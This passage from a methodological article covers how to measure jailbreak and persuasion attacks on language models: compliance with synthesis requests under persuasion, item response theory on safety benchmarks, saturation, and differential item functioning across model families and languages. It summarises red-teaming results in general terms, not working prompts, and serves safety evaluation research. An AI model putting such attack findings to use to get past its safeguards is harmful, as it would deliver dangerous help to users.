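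The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), avoided many of these cases by design. The researchers first tried out many regulated substances, then chose six from the range in which models neither always refused nor always complied. In 126,000 conversations, they asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make these substances. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was positive in all 21 combinations of model and persuasion principle, and statistically significant in 19.

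### From one model to several

Random assignment can show that an attack caused a single model to comply more often. The two groups of conversations with GPT-4o mini differed systematically only in the persuasive element, so that element caused the extra compliance. Pairing can show the same when the two versions of a request differ only in the attack. In both designs, the conclusion applies to the requests, control messages and judge that the tester used. For example, a tester can use a thousand conversations about lidocaine to estimate the effect on that request very precisely, but will learn little about other requests.

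Comparing the robustness of different models requires the same attack on the same requests, which the two persuasion studies did not use. They started from nearly the same average, 33.3% and 35.3%, and the rise was larger in the first by every measure, but that difference alone doesn't show that the newer models are more robust. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, the researchers wrote subtler messages after finding that newer models often noticed a persuasion tactic and then complied less. For example, they hid the time pressure in a list of dull technical details. The old messages might well have done worse on the new models, in which case this comparison understates the gain in robustness.

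Even with identical messages and requests, a tester still has to assume that an equally strong attack adds the same number of logits, or of percentage points, to every model. Randomisation can't justify this assumption, because it balances the conversations within each model but doesn't remove the differences between the models' baselines. Unequal spreads of request difficulty are also a problem, unless the analysis is done request by request, as it is with the ratio of changed pairs.

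Paired results allow a partial check of whether an attack adds the same δ to every request on both models. If it does, the ratio of changes towards compliance to changes towards refusal should be the same on each model, apart from chance. The tester can also split the requests into easier and harder halves, using other models' responses to judge difficulty, and check whether the ratio is the same in both. If it differs, the attack would have no single strength on that scale.

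## How hard harmful requests are across large groups of models

A tester needs responses from many AI models to sort requests by difficulty. Three teams have fitted item response models to such responses, with between 29 and 192 AI models per test. One team reports that the fitted scale can tell apart models that refuse almost everything, which would make it a remedy for saturation.

### Sixty-seven models near the floor

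Spagliardi and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula separately to six safety tests:

| Test | Models | Requests | Models with a safety score above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Red Team | 77 | 1,000 | 67 |
| HarmBench | 77 | 400 | 19 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 77 | 100 | Some |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 82 | 5,694 | None |
| SafetyBench | 29 | 11,435 | None |
| WMDP (biology) | 29 | 1,273 | None |

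SafetyBench and WMDP are multiple-choice exams, not tests of refusal. WMDP covers biology that could help someone build a weapon. Because it counts wrong answers as safe, a model's robustness score must partly reflect how little the model knows about the subject.

The Anthropic Red Team set consists of hostile conversations that people wrote to provoke a model. The 67 models that scored high on it had estimated robustness values from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues conclude that these estimates still distinguish models after the raw scores have saturated. In their example, two models score 0.957 and 0.999, but their estimated robustness differs by nearly five units.

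Those two scores mean 43 unsafe answers and one unsafe answer out of 1,000, a difference that is clear without item response theory. Simply converting the scores to logits gives 3.1 and 6.9, a gap of 3.8. The units aren't quite the same, but any scale without an upper limit would stretch the top of the range in this way.

The fitted robustness also ranks the models in almost the same order as the raw score, with a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every test. It can add information only by accounting for which requests a model failed, and there is little evidence that this helps. When the team drew 51 requests at random from the Anthropic set, robustness estimates reproduced the full ranking about as well as a simple count of safe answers (0.79 against 0.78). With 260 requests, the simple count did better (0.96 against 0.91). The comparison somewhat favors the simple count, because the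 full ranking was itself based on simple counts.

### How much one unsafe answer matters

Suppose that all 1,000 requests are equally difficult and have a discrimination of 1. A model's robustness above that difficulty is then just the logit of its score:

| Unsafe answers | Score | Robustness | Standard error | Change after one more unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | Infinite | None | Infinite |
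| 1 | 0.999 | 6.9 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| 2 | 0.998 | 6.2 | 0.71 | −0.41 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 5.3 | 0.45 | −0.18 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 4.6 | 0.32 | −0.10 |
| 43 | 0.957 | 3.1 | 0.16 | −0.02 |

The estimate is least certain where the scale stretches most. For the model with one unsafe answer, an exact 95% interval runs from about 5.2 to 10.6. A second model would need about eight unsafe answers to differ from it by more than chance would usually produce. The long scale therefore separates the top of this group from the bottom, as the raw score does, but it can't reliably rank models that gave one, two or five unsafe answers.

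Spagliardi and colleagues get steadier estimates than these because they add a prior, an assumption about robustness made before looking at a model's responses. Their prior is a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If every discrimination were 1, their method would set the robustness estimate equal to the number of unsafe answers the formula predicts minus the number observed. An estimate of 6.06 for a model with one unsafe answer would then mean the formula predicted about seven. Changing one answer would move the estimate by only about 0.12, and the paper's formula for the standard error would give about 0.35.

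Most of that steadiness comes from the prior rather than the responses. In this simplified case, the estimate without the prior would be about 8, with a standard error of 1. The prior also fits these models badly, since it puts the chance of a robustness above 6 at less than one in a billion. It shifts estimates most for the models that the method is meant to separate. The real discriminations are unequal, so the true figures will differ, but the paper doesn't report standard errors for the 67 models.

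The judge's mistakes add further uncertainty that standard errors don't include. On the Anthropic set, the team counted any response below the judge's highest safety grade as unsafe. If the judge gave a lower grade to one safe response in a thousand, a perfectly safe model would score 0.999 on average. Near the floor, differences between models may therefore come from how often the judge made a mistake.

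### How much the requests differ

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a much wider range of models, from a billion parameters to about a trillion. They began with 5,255 requests in eight tests and collected one response to each request. They dropped 188 requests (3.6%) because the responses lacked a valid score or every model got the same result.

The other 5,067 requests aren't necessarily useful for comparing leading models, because a request stays in the set if even one model responds differently from the rest. If 191 models refuse a request and one weak model answers it, the request helps to identify very weak models but barely helps to distinguish among the others. When the team narrowed the group to the 134 models with complete scores, another 12 requests lost all variation.

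Dropping unanimous requests makes sense for ranking models without an attack, but it could remove the best requests for measuring an attack's strength. If a model has a robustness of 3 and a request has a difficulty of −2, then with a discrimination of 1, the model handles the request safely 99.3% of the time. An attack of strength 5 would lower that to 50%, where each response is most informative. A tester who chose requests using only responses to their plain versions might have discarded this one.

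Discrimination varies widely too. Spagliardi and colleagues divided its standard deviation by its mean and found ratios from 0.46 on SimpleSafetyTests to 0.97 on WMDP, with 0.61 on HarmBench. In the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, discrimination averaged 2.72 and ranged from 0.27 to 8.11, although the most extreme fitted values in such studies are partly noise.

An attack of strength 0.5 would lower a 50% chance of a safe response to 47% on a request at the bottom of that range and to 2% on one at the top.

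### One kind of robustness or three

A single number can describe a model's robustness only if models that are safer on one kind of request also tend to be safer on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying traits that could explain the correlations between many measurements. They estimated each model's robustness separately on each of the eight tests, then analysed the eight estimates for 134 models.

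One factor explained 47% of the variance in those estimates, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. These percentages describe differences between models' overall results on the tests, not their individual responses. The team preferred three factors and named them as follows:

| Factor | Tests | How the responses were judged |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB at one end, OR-Bench-Hard at the other | Language models |
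| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scoring models |

OR-Bench-Hard contains harmless requests that look harmful, and a model does well by answering them. Models that did well on HarmBench or SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. High robustness on harmful requests can therefore mean that a model recognises harm, or just that it refuses a lot.

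Zhang and colleagues concluded instead that safety is mainly one-dimensional. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues used only harmful requests and no truthfulness questions, so they couldn't have found a truthfulness factor. Excessive refusal wouldn't have added a dimension either, since in the larger study it is the opposite end of refusal strictness. Tests within the refusal strictness factor agree closely, with a correlation of 0.89 between robustness on HarmBench and robustness on SORRY-Bench.

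The standards of proof also differ, because Zhang and colleagues' threefold cutoff allows for smaller factors. Their 61 test-takers were 16 base models run at several randomness settings, and robustness hardly changed between settings of the same model, so they had little chance of finding a second trait. The Grok models gave unsafe responses up to 28% of the time, compared with at most 12% for any other family, and that gap alone could produce a strong first factor.

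AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both consist of requests that a model should refuse, yet neither falls under refusal strictness in the larger study. The judges may explain this, because each of the three factors corresponds to a different kind of judge. Two tests that look for set refusal phrases could agree because they share the same mistakes. Scoring all the harmful requests with one judge would show whether contextual harm is still a separate factor.

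Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are cautious about the third factor. When they fitted several traits directly to the individual responses, adding a second trait greatly improved predictions for models left out of the fit, while adding a third improved them by less than half as much. The two-trait version had the best BIC. Their firm conclusion is that there are at least two traits.

For attack research, a single robustness value looks reasonable for plain harmful requests scored by one judge, but it is less clear whether that value also covers attacked requests. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), which tests whether safety survives changes of style, falls in the same factor as HarmBench. This is weak evidence that models that resist stylistic attacks also tend to refuse plain harmful requests, but changing the style is only one way to attack a model.

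### The floor in current system cards

Leading models now refuse harmful requests so reliably that their developers have had to look for harder tests. OpenAI replaced its saturated standard test with a harder set called Production Benchmarks, and warned in its December 2025 system card for GPT-5.2 that error rates on this set don't represent ordinary use. In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests drawn from real use and from people trying to get past the models' safeguards. It reported that Astra was safer on these requests and refused fewer harmless ones.

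Attacked requests leave more room for models' scores to differ. OpenAI reported refusal rates on cybersecurity attacks of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for Sol, a difference of 32.5 percentage points, or about 2.0 logits. On the older set of non-violent crime requests in the GPT-5 card, gpt-5-thinking scored 0.995 and o3 scored 0.985. They differ by only one percentage point, but by 1.1 logits, which is more than half the difference in logits between Astra and Sol.

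Anthropic's cards follow a similar pattern. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 had kept high rates of harmless responses to single harmful messages and performed comparably to Opus 4.8 on safeguards overall. Two models with attack success rates near zero would look alike even if one were more robust. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said it had updated its tests of longer conversations to keep up with new hostile behaviour.

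Claude Fable 5 complied with none of the 360 plain requests in the leaderboard by Timm and colleagues, but if those requests were a random sample of their kind, the true share that would succeed could still be as high as 0.8%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

When developers build a harder test from earlier models' failures, some requests get in only because a model happened to fail once, since responses are partly random. The same model would do better on those requests if tested again, so a newer model can appear to have improved when it hasn't. Developers can avoid this by also collecting fresh responses from the old model.

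According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026), the toxicity test RealToxicityPrompts was saturated by 2023, meaning it could no longer distinguish versions of GPT, but researchers still used it widely after 2024. The paper argues that developers should publish the result for every request along with the average. Anyone could then check whether a small change in the average came from a few unusual requests.

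### Studies that include the attack

The large studies by Spagliardi and Fonseca Rivera and their colleagues estimate how robust models are, not how strong attacks are. Most of their requests are direct, and those with hostile wording, as in the Anthropic set, have no plain version to compare them with. The language terms that Zhang and colleagues fitted come closest to measuring attack strength, but a translated request isn't necessarily an attack.

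*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) fitted a Rasch model to the responses of 79 models to jailbreaks. It predicted a new model's attack success rate from only five responses, with an average error of 12.5 percentage points. This helps a developer decide which models need better defences, but it doesn't estimate how strong any attack is.

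At least two studies estimate the effects of the AI model, the request and the attack together. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) tested models with text prompts and with prompts that combined text and images. It used a mixed-effects logistic regression, in which the logit of success is a sum of terms for the model, the attack strategy, the kind of harm and several other features, plus an adjustment for each prompt and each participant. As Zhang and colleagues point out, Rasch's formula is a special case of this kind of regression, so the adjustment for a prompt corresponds to request difficulty.

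Those adjustments had a standard deviation of 1.92 logits, which is large enough to distort a comparison of averages. For example, an attack that adds 1.5 logits to every request would raise the success rate against a model from 50% to 82% if all the requests were equally difficult. If difficulty were normally distributed with that standard deviation, the rate would rise to only about 72%, and the odds ratio calculated from the averages would be 2.6 instead of 4.5. The split examples used earlier to show this distortion were therefore not unrealistic.

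The second study, *Same Model, Different Weakness*, fitted a similar regression to data from 363 prompts and 18 human raters and counted any rating above the lowest level of harm as a success. The regression let the strength of each attack strategy vary between English and Spanish.

Both regressions assume that an attack is equally strong on every model, so they can't show that it works better on one model than another. Their baseline is also an attack that adds noise, rather than no attack, so they can rank attacks but can't show how much more effective any of them is than a plain request.

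*Escaping Alignment* (2026), by contrast, studied one attack but examined each request in much more detail. The attack makes many random changes to a request until one version works. The main experiments used 100 altered versions of each request and 300 responses to each version, or 30,000 responses per request. For every model, the paper estimated the average susceptibility to the attack, how much susceptibility varied between requests, and how safe the model was to begin with.

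The study also handles requests that never succeeded better than most studies do. Leaving them out would make a model look less resistant to attack than it is, so the analysis treats them as censored, meaning that their success rates are known only to be too low to have produced a success. To make models comparable, however, the experimenters adjusted the amount of random change until the average success rate was between 1% and 5% on each model. This kept the results away from zero, but the attack then differed from model to model.

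Stanford AIMS Lab's *JailbreakBench* has results for 2,001 items under five attack methods, but it covers only ten models, and the lab marks the set as saturated. With ten models and a discrimination of 1, the standard error of an item's difficulty would be at least 0.63, even if every model were perfectly matched to the item. An attack's strength could be estimated much more precisely if it were fitted as one shared term.

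## Requests whose difficulty differs between kinds of model

The item response formulas so far assign each request a single difficulty that applies to all models. That is wrong if, for example, one developer has trained its models to be unusually strict about drugs. Psychometricians say a request shows differential item functioning (DIF) when models from different groups have different chances of handling it safely despite having the same overall robustness. A tester who ignores DIF can mistake a developer's policy on one topic for general robustness, or an attack's success on a few requests for general strength.

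### Equal robustness, unequal difficulty

Suppose two families of models, A and B, both have a robustness of 1 and are tested on 100 requests with difficulty 0. B's developer has trained its models under a stricter policy on drugs, which lowers the difficulty of the ten drug requests to −1 for B. Both families handle the other 90 requests safely 73% of the time. On the drug requests, A's rate is also 73% but B's is 88%, so those ten requests show DIF of one logit.

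A third family, C, has a robustness of 2 and no special policy. It handles each of the 100 requests safely 88% of the time, more often than A does, but none of the requests shows DIF between A and C, because any model with a robustness of 2 would do equally well. Dorans and Holland (1992), in *DIF Detection and Description*, call a plain difference between groups "impact" and distinguish it from DIF, which requires comparing equally robust models.

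Two groups of models can differ in average safety without clear evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) on any request. In HarmBench results for 81 models, Stewart and colleagues found that closed models handled 77.6% of requests safely on average and open models 50.7%. Once they had matched models on robustness, no request showed DIF between the two groups strong enough to pass their statistical cutoff.

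### Three ways to detect it

The Mantel–Haenszel method compares models that have similar total scores. Holland and Thayer (1986), in *Differential Item Functioning and the Mantel-Haenszel Procedure*, described how to use it for DIF. The tester sorts models into levels by their number of safe responses and makes a two-by-two table for each level, with family on one side and the outcome on the studied request on the other. Here are three such tables in one, for 35 models from each family:

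| Total score | A, safe | A, unsafe | B, safe | B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| High | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

B's models handled the request safely more often than A's at every score level: 50% against 20%, 80% against 50%, and 100% against 80%. The overall rates are nearly equal, at 66% for B and 63% for A, because most of B's models have low scores and most of A's have high ones.

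To combine the tables, the tester multiplies B's safe count by A's unsafe count at each level, divides by the number of models at that level, and adds up the results. The tester then does the same with B's unsafe count and A's safe count, and divides the first total by the second:

(10×4/25 + 8×5/20 + 5×4/25) ÷ (10×1/25 + 2×5/20 + 0×16/25) = 4.4 ÷ 0.9 = 4.9

When the score levels are combined, B's odds of a safe response are about 4.9 times A's at equal total scores, a difference of 1.6 logits. The ratio at the high level alone would be infinite, because none of B's models failed there.

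With only 70 models, the estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of 0.77 and a 95% interval from about 0.1 to 3.1 logits. The Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, sorts DIF into three size categories, which Winsteps' *Mantel and Mantel-Haenszel DIF statistics* converts to logits. DIF counts as moderate to large if it is at least 0.64 logits and reliably above 0.43. The example's 1.6 logits would count only as slight to moderate, because the interval extends below 0.43. *DIF detection* describes a comparison in which the Mantel–Haenszel method detected differences between men and women with groups of 1,000 but not with groups of 100, while a method based on Rasch's formula still detected them with the smaller groups. Few studies of AI models have even 100 models in each group.

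Logistic regression can find a kind of DIF that the Mantel–Haenszel method misses. For each request, the tester fits

logit P(safe) = c₀ + c₁S + c₂G + c₃SG

where S is the model's total score or estimated robustness, and G is 0 for family A and 1 for family B. If c₂ differs from zero and c₃ doesn't, B has the same advantage in logits at every level, which is uniform DIF. If c₃ differs from zero, the gap changes with robustness, which is non-uniform DIF. For example, if the logit is S for A and 2S for B, then B's weaker models do worse than A's (12% against 27% at S = −1) and its stronger models do better (88% against 73% at S = 1). With equal numbers of models at those two levels, the Mantel–Haenszel ratio would be exactly 1 and would suggest no DIF at all.

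Lord's chi-square works from the item response curves. The tester fits a curve to the request separately for each family, puts both on one scale, and checks whether they differ by more than their errors would explain. If only the difficulties can differ, the statistic is

(b_A − b_B)² ÷ (SE_A² + SE_B²)

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time. The full version also compares discriminations, so it can detect non-uniform DIF.

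A tester can use this formula to estimate roughly how many models are needed. With *n* models in each family, all close to the request's difficulty, and a discrimination of 1, each squared standard error is 4/*n*. A difference of one logit then gives a statistic of *n*/8, which exceeds 3.84 only when each family has at least 31 models. With 31 models per family, the tester would still detect a true difference of one logit only about half the time.

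### Anchors and the circularity of choosing them

The responses of families A and B have a second explanation. B could have a robustness of 2 and no special policy on drugs, while the 90 other requests are one unit harder for B than for A. B would still handle those 90 safely 73% of the time and the drug requests 88% of the time. Both explanations predict the same responses, so no amount of data can distinguish them.

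Testers settle the matter by choosing anchor requests, which they assume are equally difficult for both families. (Anchors also link tests that use different requests.) The analysis finds DIF in the ten drug requests if the anchors come from the 90 ordinary requests, and in the 90 ordinary requests if the anchors come from the drug requests. Choosing anchors by testing for DIF is circular, because the test itself needs anchors.

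A common approach is to test each request using all the others as temporary anchors. This assumes that DIF in one direction cancels DIF in the other. In the example it doesn't, because all the DIF favours B. With ten drug requests the error is small, and the ordinary requests look about 0.1 logits too hard for B. With 40 drug requests out of 100, the 60 ordinary ones would look 0.4 logits too hard for B, and the drug requests would look only 0.6 logits easier instead of 1. With enough models, the tester would flag all 100 requests as having DIF. *Anchor Point Selection* reports that this strategy produces far too many false alarms when DIF is unbalanced.

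Matching on total scores has the same weakness, since the total includes the requests with DIF. According to *A New Stopping Criterion for Rasch Trees*, the total is a good basis for matching only if no request has DIF or the DIF cancels out, and both are unlikely. The usual remedy is purification, in which the tester removes the requests with the most DIF from the total or the anchors and repeats the analysis until the list of removed requests stops changing. *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items* points out that purification itself assumes a reasonably large set of requests without DIF. *Assessing Measurement Invariance With Bifactor IRT Models* warns that different starting anchors can also lead to different final lists.

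So "B is strict about drugs" is a better description than "B is lax about everything except drugs" only because it needs fewer exceptions. Information about how B's developer trained its models would be stronger evidence than the responses.

### How saturation hides DIF and creates it

A saturated test can make a request appear to have DIF when it has none. Suppose the models in one family have a robustness of 4 and those in another 6, and a tester gives both families 100 requests of difficulty 0. About 16% of the weaker models and 78% of the stronger ones will refuse all 100. The tester treats these models as matched because they all have perfect scores. But the weaker ones refuse a request of difficulty 5 only 27% of the time, and the stronger ones 73%. The resulting odds ratio of 7.4 looks like very large DIF, although the request is equally difficult for both families.

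*An Analytical Evaluation of Two Common-Odds Ratios as Population Indicators of DIF*, a report on educational tests, found that matching on observed total scores gave similar odds ratios to matching on true ability in large samples, even when the groups had fairly different abilities. This result probably doesn't extend to a test on which most models get the same score.

Saturation can also hide DIF. If one family handles a request safely 99% of the time, another family with a one-logit advantage does so 99.6% of the time. With 50 models in each family, there is an even chance that no model responds unsafely, in which case the request provides no information about DIF. If the first family's rate were 50%, the same advantage would produce a gap of 23 percentage points.

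These problems have limited existing studies. Stewart and colleagues had to leave out three of the four sets of harmful requests they wanted to examine, because models responded safely to them 92% to 94% of the time on average. In the multilingual study by Zhang and colleagues, the Mantel–Haenszel method gave no result for about 32% of request-language combinations, because some score levels had too few models or none.

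### OpenAI and Anthropic models on HarmBench

HarmBench was the only set that still separated the models. Stewart and colleagues sorted 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models into three bands of robustness and compared them on 398 HarmBench requests. To set a cutoff, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses without differential item functioning (DIF) and recorded the largest Mantel–Haenszel result in each. Thirteen of the real requests had results above 95% of those maximums, and 17 passed the cutoff in a logistic regression.

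Nearly all of these flags disappeared when the researchers matched models on robustness estimated separately for HarmBench's direct, embedded and copyright requests. The Mantel–Haenszel method then flagged one request and the regression flagged two. One reading is that the developers' models differ in how their robustness varies across kinds of request, and that using a single robustness value made this look like DIF. Stewart and colleagues caution that a narrower estimate can also hide a real difference between developers, because it comes from the same requests they are testing.

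The few remaining flags are weak evidence that DIF is rare. For a request with a discrimination of 1, the standard error of the difference in difficulty between groups of 21 and 11 models would be about 0.74 logits, even if every model's ability exactly matched the request's difficulty. The difference would have to be about 1.5 logits to be statistically significant if only that request were tested, and nearly 3 after a standard correction for testing 398 requests. With a looser cutoff applied to each request separately, the Mantel–Haenszel method flagged 94 requests, while about 20 would be expected by chance. Some of the excess may arise because models from the same developer share training methods, so their results aren't independent.

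### The same requests in ten languages

The groups in a DIF analysis can also be versions of a test, such as the ten languages in which Zhang and colleagues put the same requests to the same 61 configurations. With *u* for a model's adjustment to a language, their formula is

P(safe) = σ(a(θ + u − b − γ − τ))

The model's robustness in English is θ, and the request's difficulty in English is b. The term γ is the extra difficulty that a language adds to every request, and τ, the DIF, is the extra difficulty it adds to one particular request. A request can be harder to handle in Swahili than in English without any DIF if all requests become harder by the same amount.

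To choose anchors, the researchers kept only requests with safety rates between 5% and 95%, because requests outside that range provide little information. For each remaining request, they averaged Lord's chi-square between English and each other language, then chose the 40 requests with the lowest averages. Ordinary purification had failed with and without this filter. With the filter, it left no anchors because almost every request shifted in at least one language. Without it, the remaining anchors covered such a narrow range of difficulty that the analysis could barely separate γ from τ.

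The 40 anchors also show some DIF. Logistic regression flagged them for non-uniform DIF in an average of 3.0 of the nine non-English languages, compared with 5.6 for the other candidates. The formula therefore allows the anchors' τ to differ slightly from zero.

Simulations show when this way of choosing anchors breaks down. The researchers gave DIF to half the requests in artificial data and checked how many of those ended up among the 40 anchors:

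| Direction of the DIF | Share of anchors with DIF | Share if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| Half harder, half easier | 4% | 50% |
| Mixed as in the real estimates | 27% | 50% |
| All harder | 60% | 50% |

When all the DIF was in the same direction, the method did worse than choosing at random because it treated the affected half as the norm. The middle row is weaker evidence than it looks because the "real estimates" depend on the anchors that the simulation is meant to check.

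Twenty-two configurations were unexpectedly least safe in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok models gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. When the researchers used only one randomness setting per model, six of the 16 underlying models were least safe in English.

Poor comprehension, which could make a model look safe in Bengali, explains little here. In a check of Grok's responses in four languages, 2.2% showed that the model had failed to understand the request, and excluding those responses changed the rates by less than one percentage point. On a second set of requests, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight Grok configurations had dropped out of that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it, so the matching totals overstate the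 agreement between the two sets.

This reversal reflects *u*, how a whole model changes between languages, rather than DIF in particular requests. If translation is treated as an attack, its strength differs between model families in size and even in sign, because it made some families less safe and others safer.

Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, although bad translations did contribute to DIF among the extreme cases. The largest τ, 8.6 logits, belongs to the Swahili version of a request about hot-wiring a car. The Bengali version, with a τ of 8.2, asks how to warm a car up. The judge labelled 57% of the responses to it unsafe, although a literal answer would be harmless. Native speakers also reviewed 30 perfect translations with an extreme τ and thought that 12 might not carry over culturally, such as a request that depends on knowing what an American Social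 Security number is.

### Evidence from capability tests

Two larger studies of DIF among AI models use capability tests, in which a response is right or wrong and refusal is not a factor. The studies show how common DIF can be and how it can affect rankings, but safety tests may behave differently.

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 small models translated mathematics problems and a translated general-knowledge exam. After allowing for the overall difficulty of each language, they found significant differential item functioning (DIF) relative to English in 48.3% of the mathematics problems they tested and 31.8% of the exam questions. The average shift was 1.14 logits in mathematics and 1.50 in the exam. Swahili was the most affected language in the exam, with 69% of questions flagged.

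Those percentages leave out the anchors, which were the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. In mathematics, 63 of the 250 problems served as anchors and the researchers tested the other 187. If the anchors have no DIF, the share of all 250 problems with DIF is about 36%, not 48.3%. Discrimination varied much more between languages than difficulty did, so the researchers couldn't find anchors for it and didn't test for non-uniform DIF. The true extent of DIF could therefore be larger.

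Differences between model families are more relevant to comparing targets. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, looked for DIF between the Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi families on five capability tests. For each test, they kept the half of the questions with the least DIF, keeping the same balance of subjects and easiness, and ranked the models again. They chose the questions using one group of models and ranked a separate group, so no model influenced which questions it was ranked on.

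The overall rankings barely changed. But the researchers also looked at pairs of models from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other:

| Test | Pairs that reversed with low-DIF questions | Pairs that reversed with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 30.9% | 11.4% |
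| WinoGrande | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The random questions serve as a baseline because any shorter test will reverse the order of some close pairs. On four of the five tests, choosing questions with little DIF reversed many more pairs than choosing them at random. Differences between families can't explain all of that excess, because close pairs within one family also reversed more often than with random questions, though the increase was smaller. No family gained on all five tests, so the original tests don't seem to favour any one developer.

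If the same is true of safety tests, many rankings of leading models are fragile. Models with attack success rates near zero often differ by less than a percentage point, so a few requests that suit one developer's policies could decide which ranks first.

### When an attack changes the order of difficulty

An attack can also cause DIF, with plain and attacked requests as the two groups. Suppose requests for defamatory letters have a difficulty of −1 and requests for malicious code have a difficulty of 0. A role-play attack adds 3 to the difficulty of the letter requests and nothing to that of the code requests. A model with a robustness of 1 handles the plain letter requests safely 88% of the time and the plain code requests 73% of the time. The attack lowers the rate for letters to 27% and leaves the rate for code at 73%, which makes the letter requests harder than the code requests.

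On an even mix of the two kinds of request, the attack's average strength is 1.5, which is wrong for both. A tester who chose only the harder plain requests would have ended up with code requests and wrongly concluded that the attack doesn't work. Reporting the attack's strength separately for each kind avoids both errors. The comparison also doesn't require matching models on total scores, because the same models answer both versions.

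The results from Maple and colleagues contain a possible case. Without an attack, the models gave more unsafe responses on sexual content than on non-violent crimes, but under attack they gave fewer. Each category had only 24 requests, so the choice of requests could have produced this reversal. Judge errors that differ between categories could also have produced it.

DIF between families can also appear only when the requests are combined with an attack. If one developer has trained its models to recognise role-play, the plain requests might be equally difficult for every family while the role-play versions are much easier for that developer's models to refuse. Checking only the plain requests would miss this, so anchors that work without an attack need checking again with it.

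Capability can have a similar effect. In the MLCommons results, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, while attacks that encode the request or use unusual characters did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may have failed to decode the request, and that the effect could differ systematically between small and large models. An encoded request would then be an easier test for a weak model that can't read it than for a capable model that can, and the weak model would look more robust than it is.

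### A fault in the test or a real difference

Whether a tester should remove a request depends on what causes the difference in difficulty and on what the tester wants to claim, so a DIF statistic alone is not enough to decide. Zheng and Yang say that a large value is not proof that a question is unfair, and that their low-DIF questions are not a better test.

The Bengali request about warming a car is faulty because it no longer asks for anything harmful. A request that a small model can't decode is a fault in a test of refusal, but not in an estimate of how much harm the attack could do today. It is less obvious whether the copyright requests in HarmBench are faulty. Stewart and colleagues point out that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised in training. Whether it does so may matter to a publisher, but is poor evidence of how readily the model refuses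 dangerous requests.

Family B's strictness about drugs, by contrast, is a real property of its models. Someone deploying a model in a pharmacy needs to know about it, and deleting the drug requests to tidy the scale would hide it. Those requests shouldn't serve as anchors, but the tester can report them separately. A tester who wants one overall figure has to decide how much weight to give the drug requests, which is a judgement about harm rather than statistics.

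To find out why a request was flagged, testers can read the request and the responses, have people check any translations, and write new requests on the same topic. If the models still differ on the new requests, the cause is more likely a difference in policy than a fault in the original request. On HarmBench, few flags remained after Stewart and colleagues matched models by subject, and most of those were for cybercrime, where OpenAI and Anthropic may have different policies. Testers could check this with new cybercrime requests.

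## Statistical corrections for ceilings, and how they fail

If a model complies with all 100 requests under an attack, the tester can rule out a refusal rate above about 3%, because a model with a higher rate would probably have refused at least once. That puts the compliance rate at about 3.5 logits or higher. The result sets no upper limit on the logit, since a model that refuses one request in a thousand and one that refuses one in a million would both usually comply with all 100.

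When a model complies with every request, testing more requests raises the lower limit on the logit but never sets an upper limit. With 1,000 compliances in 1,000 requests, the lower limit is 5.8. If two attacks both score 100%, the difference between their strengths could still be any number, positive or negative. Statistical corrections add either finer measurements or assumptions to the data, and the results can only be as good as those additions.

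### Graded scores at the maximum

Some judges grade responses, for example from 0 for a refusal to 10 for complete help. When many responses get a 10, the average can understate the effect of the attack. Researchers often treat scores at the limit as ordinary scores. *Tobit modeling for dependent-sample t-tests and moderated regression* (Wang and Li, 2025) cites a review of psychology and education articles that found this in 57% of those using t-tests and 70% of those using analysis of variance. Discarding the capped scores makes the underestimate worse. If true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the top 20% hit the ceiling, the average is −0.11 with the capped scores included and −0.35 without them.

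The Tobit model treats a grade of 10, the maximum, as "at least 10". It assumes that the true scores follow a bell curve that continues past 10. For a response graded 6, the calculation uses the height of the curve at 6, and for a response graded 10, it uses the area under the curve above 10. The tester then finds the mean and spread that make the observed grades most probable.

Wang and Li extended the model to pairs of scores from before and after a change, which is also the design of a test with and without an attack. They simulated 128 conditions, with 1,000 sets of data for each. These are the errors in the estimated change for 100 pairs and a true effect of medium size:

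| "Before" scores at the ceiling | Ordinary estimate, equal spread | Ordinary estimate, "after" scores 1.5 times as spread out | Largest Tobit error |
|---|---|---|---|
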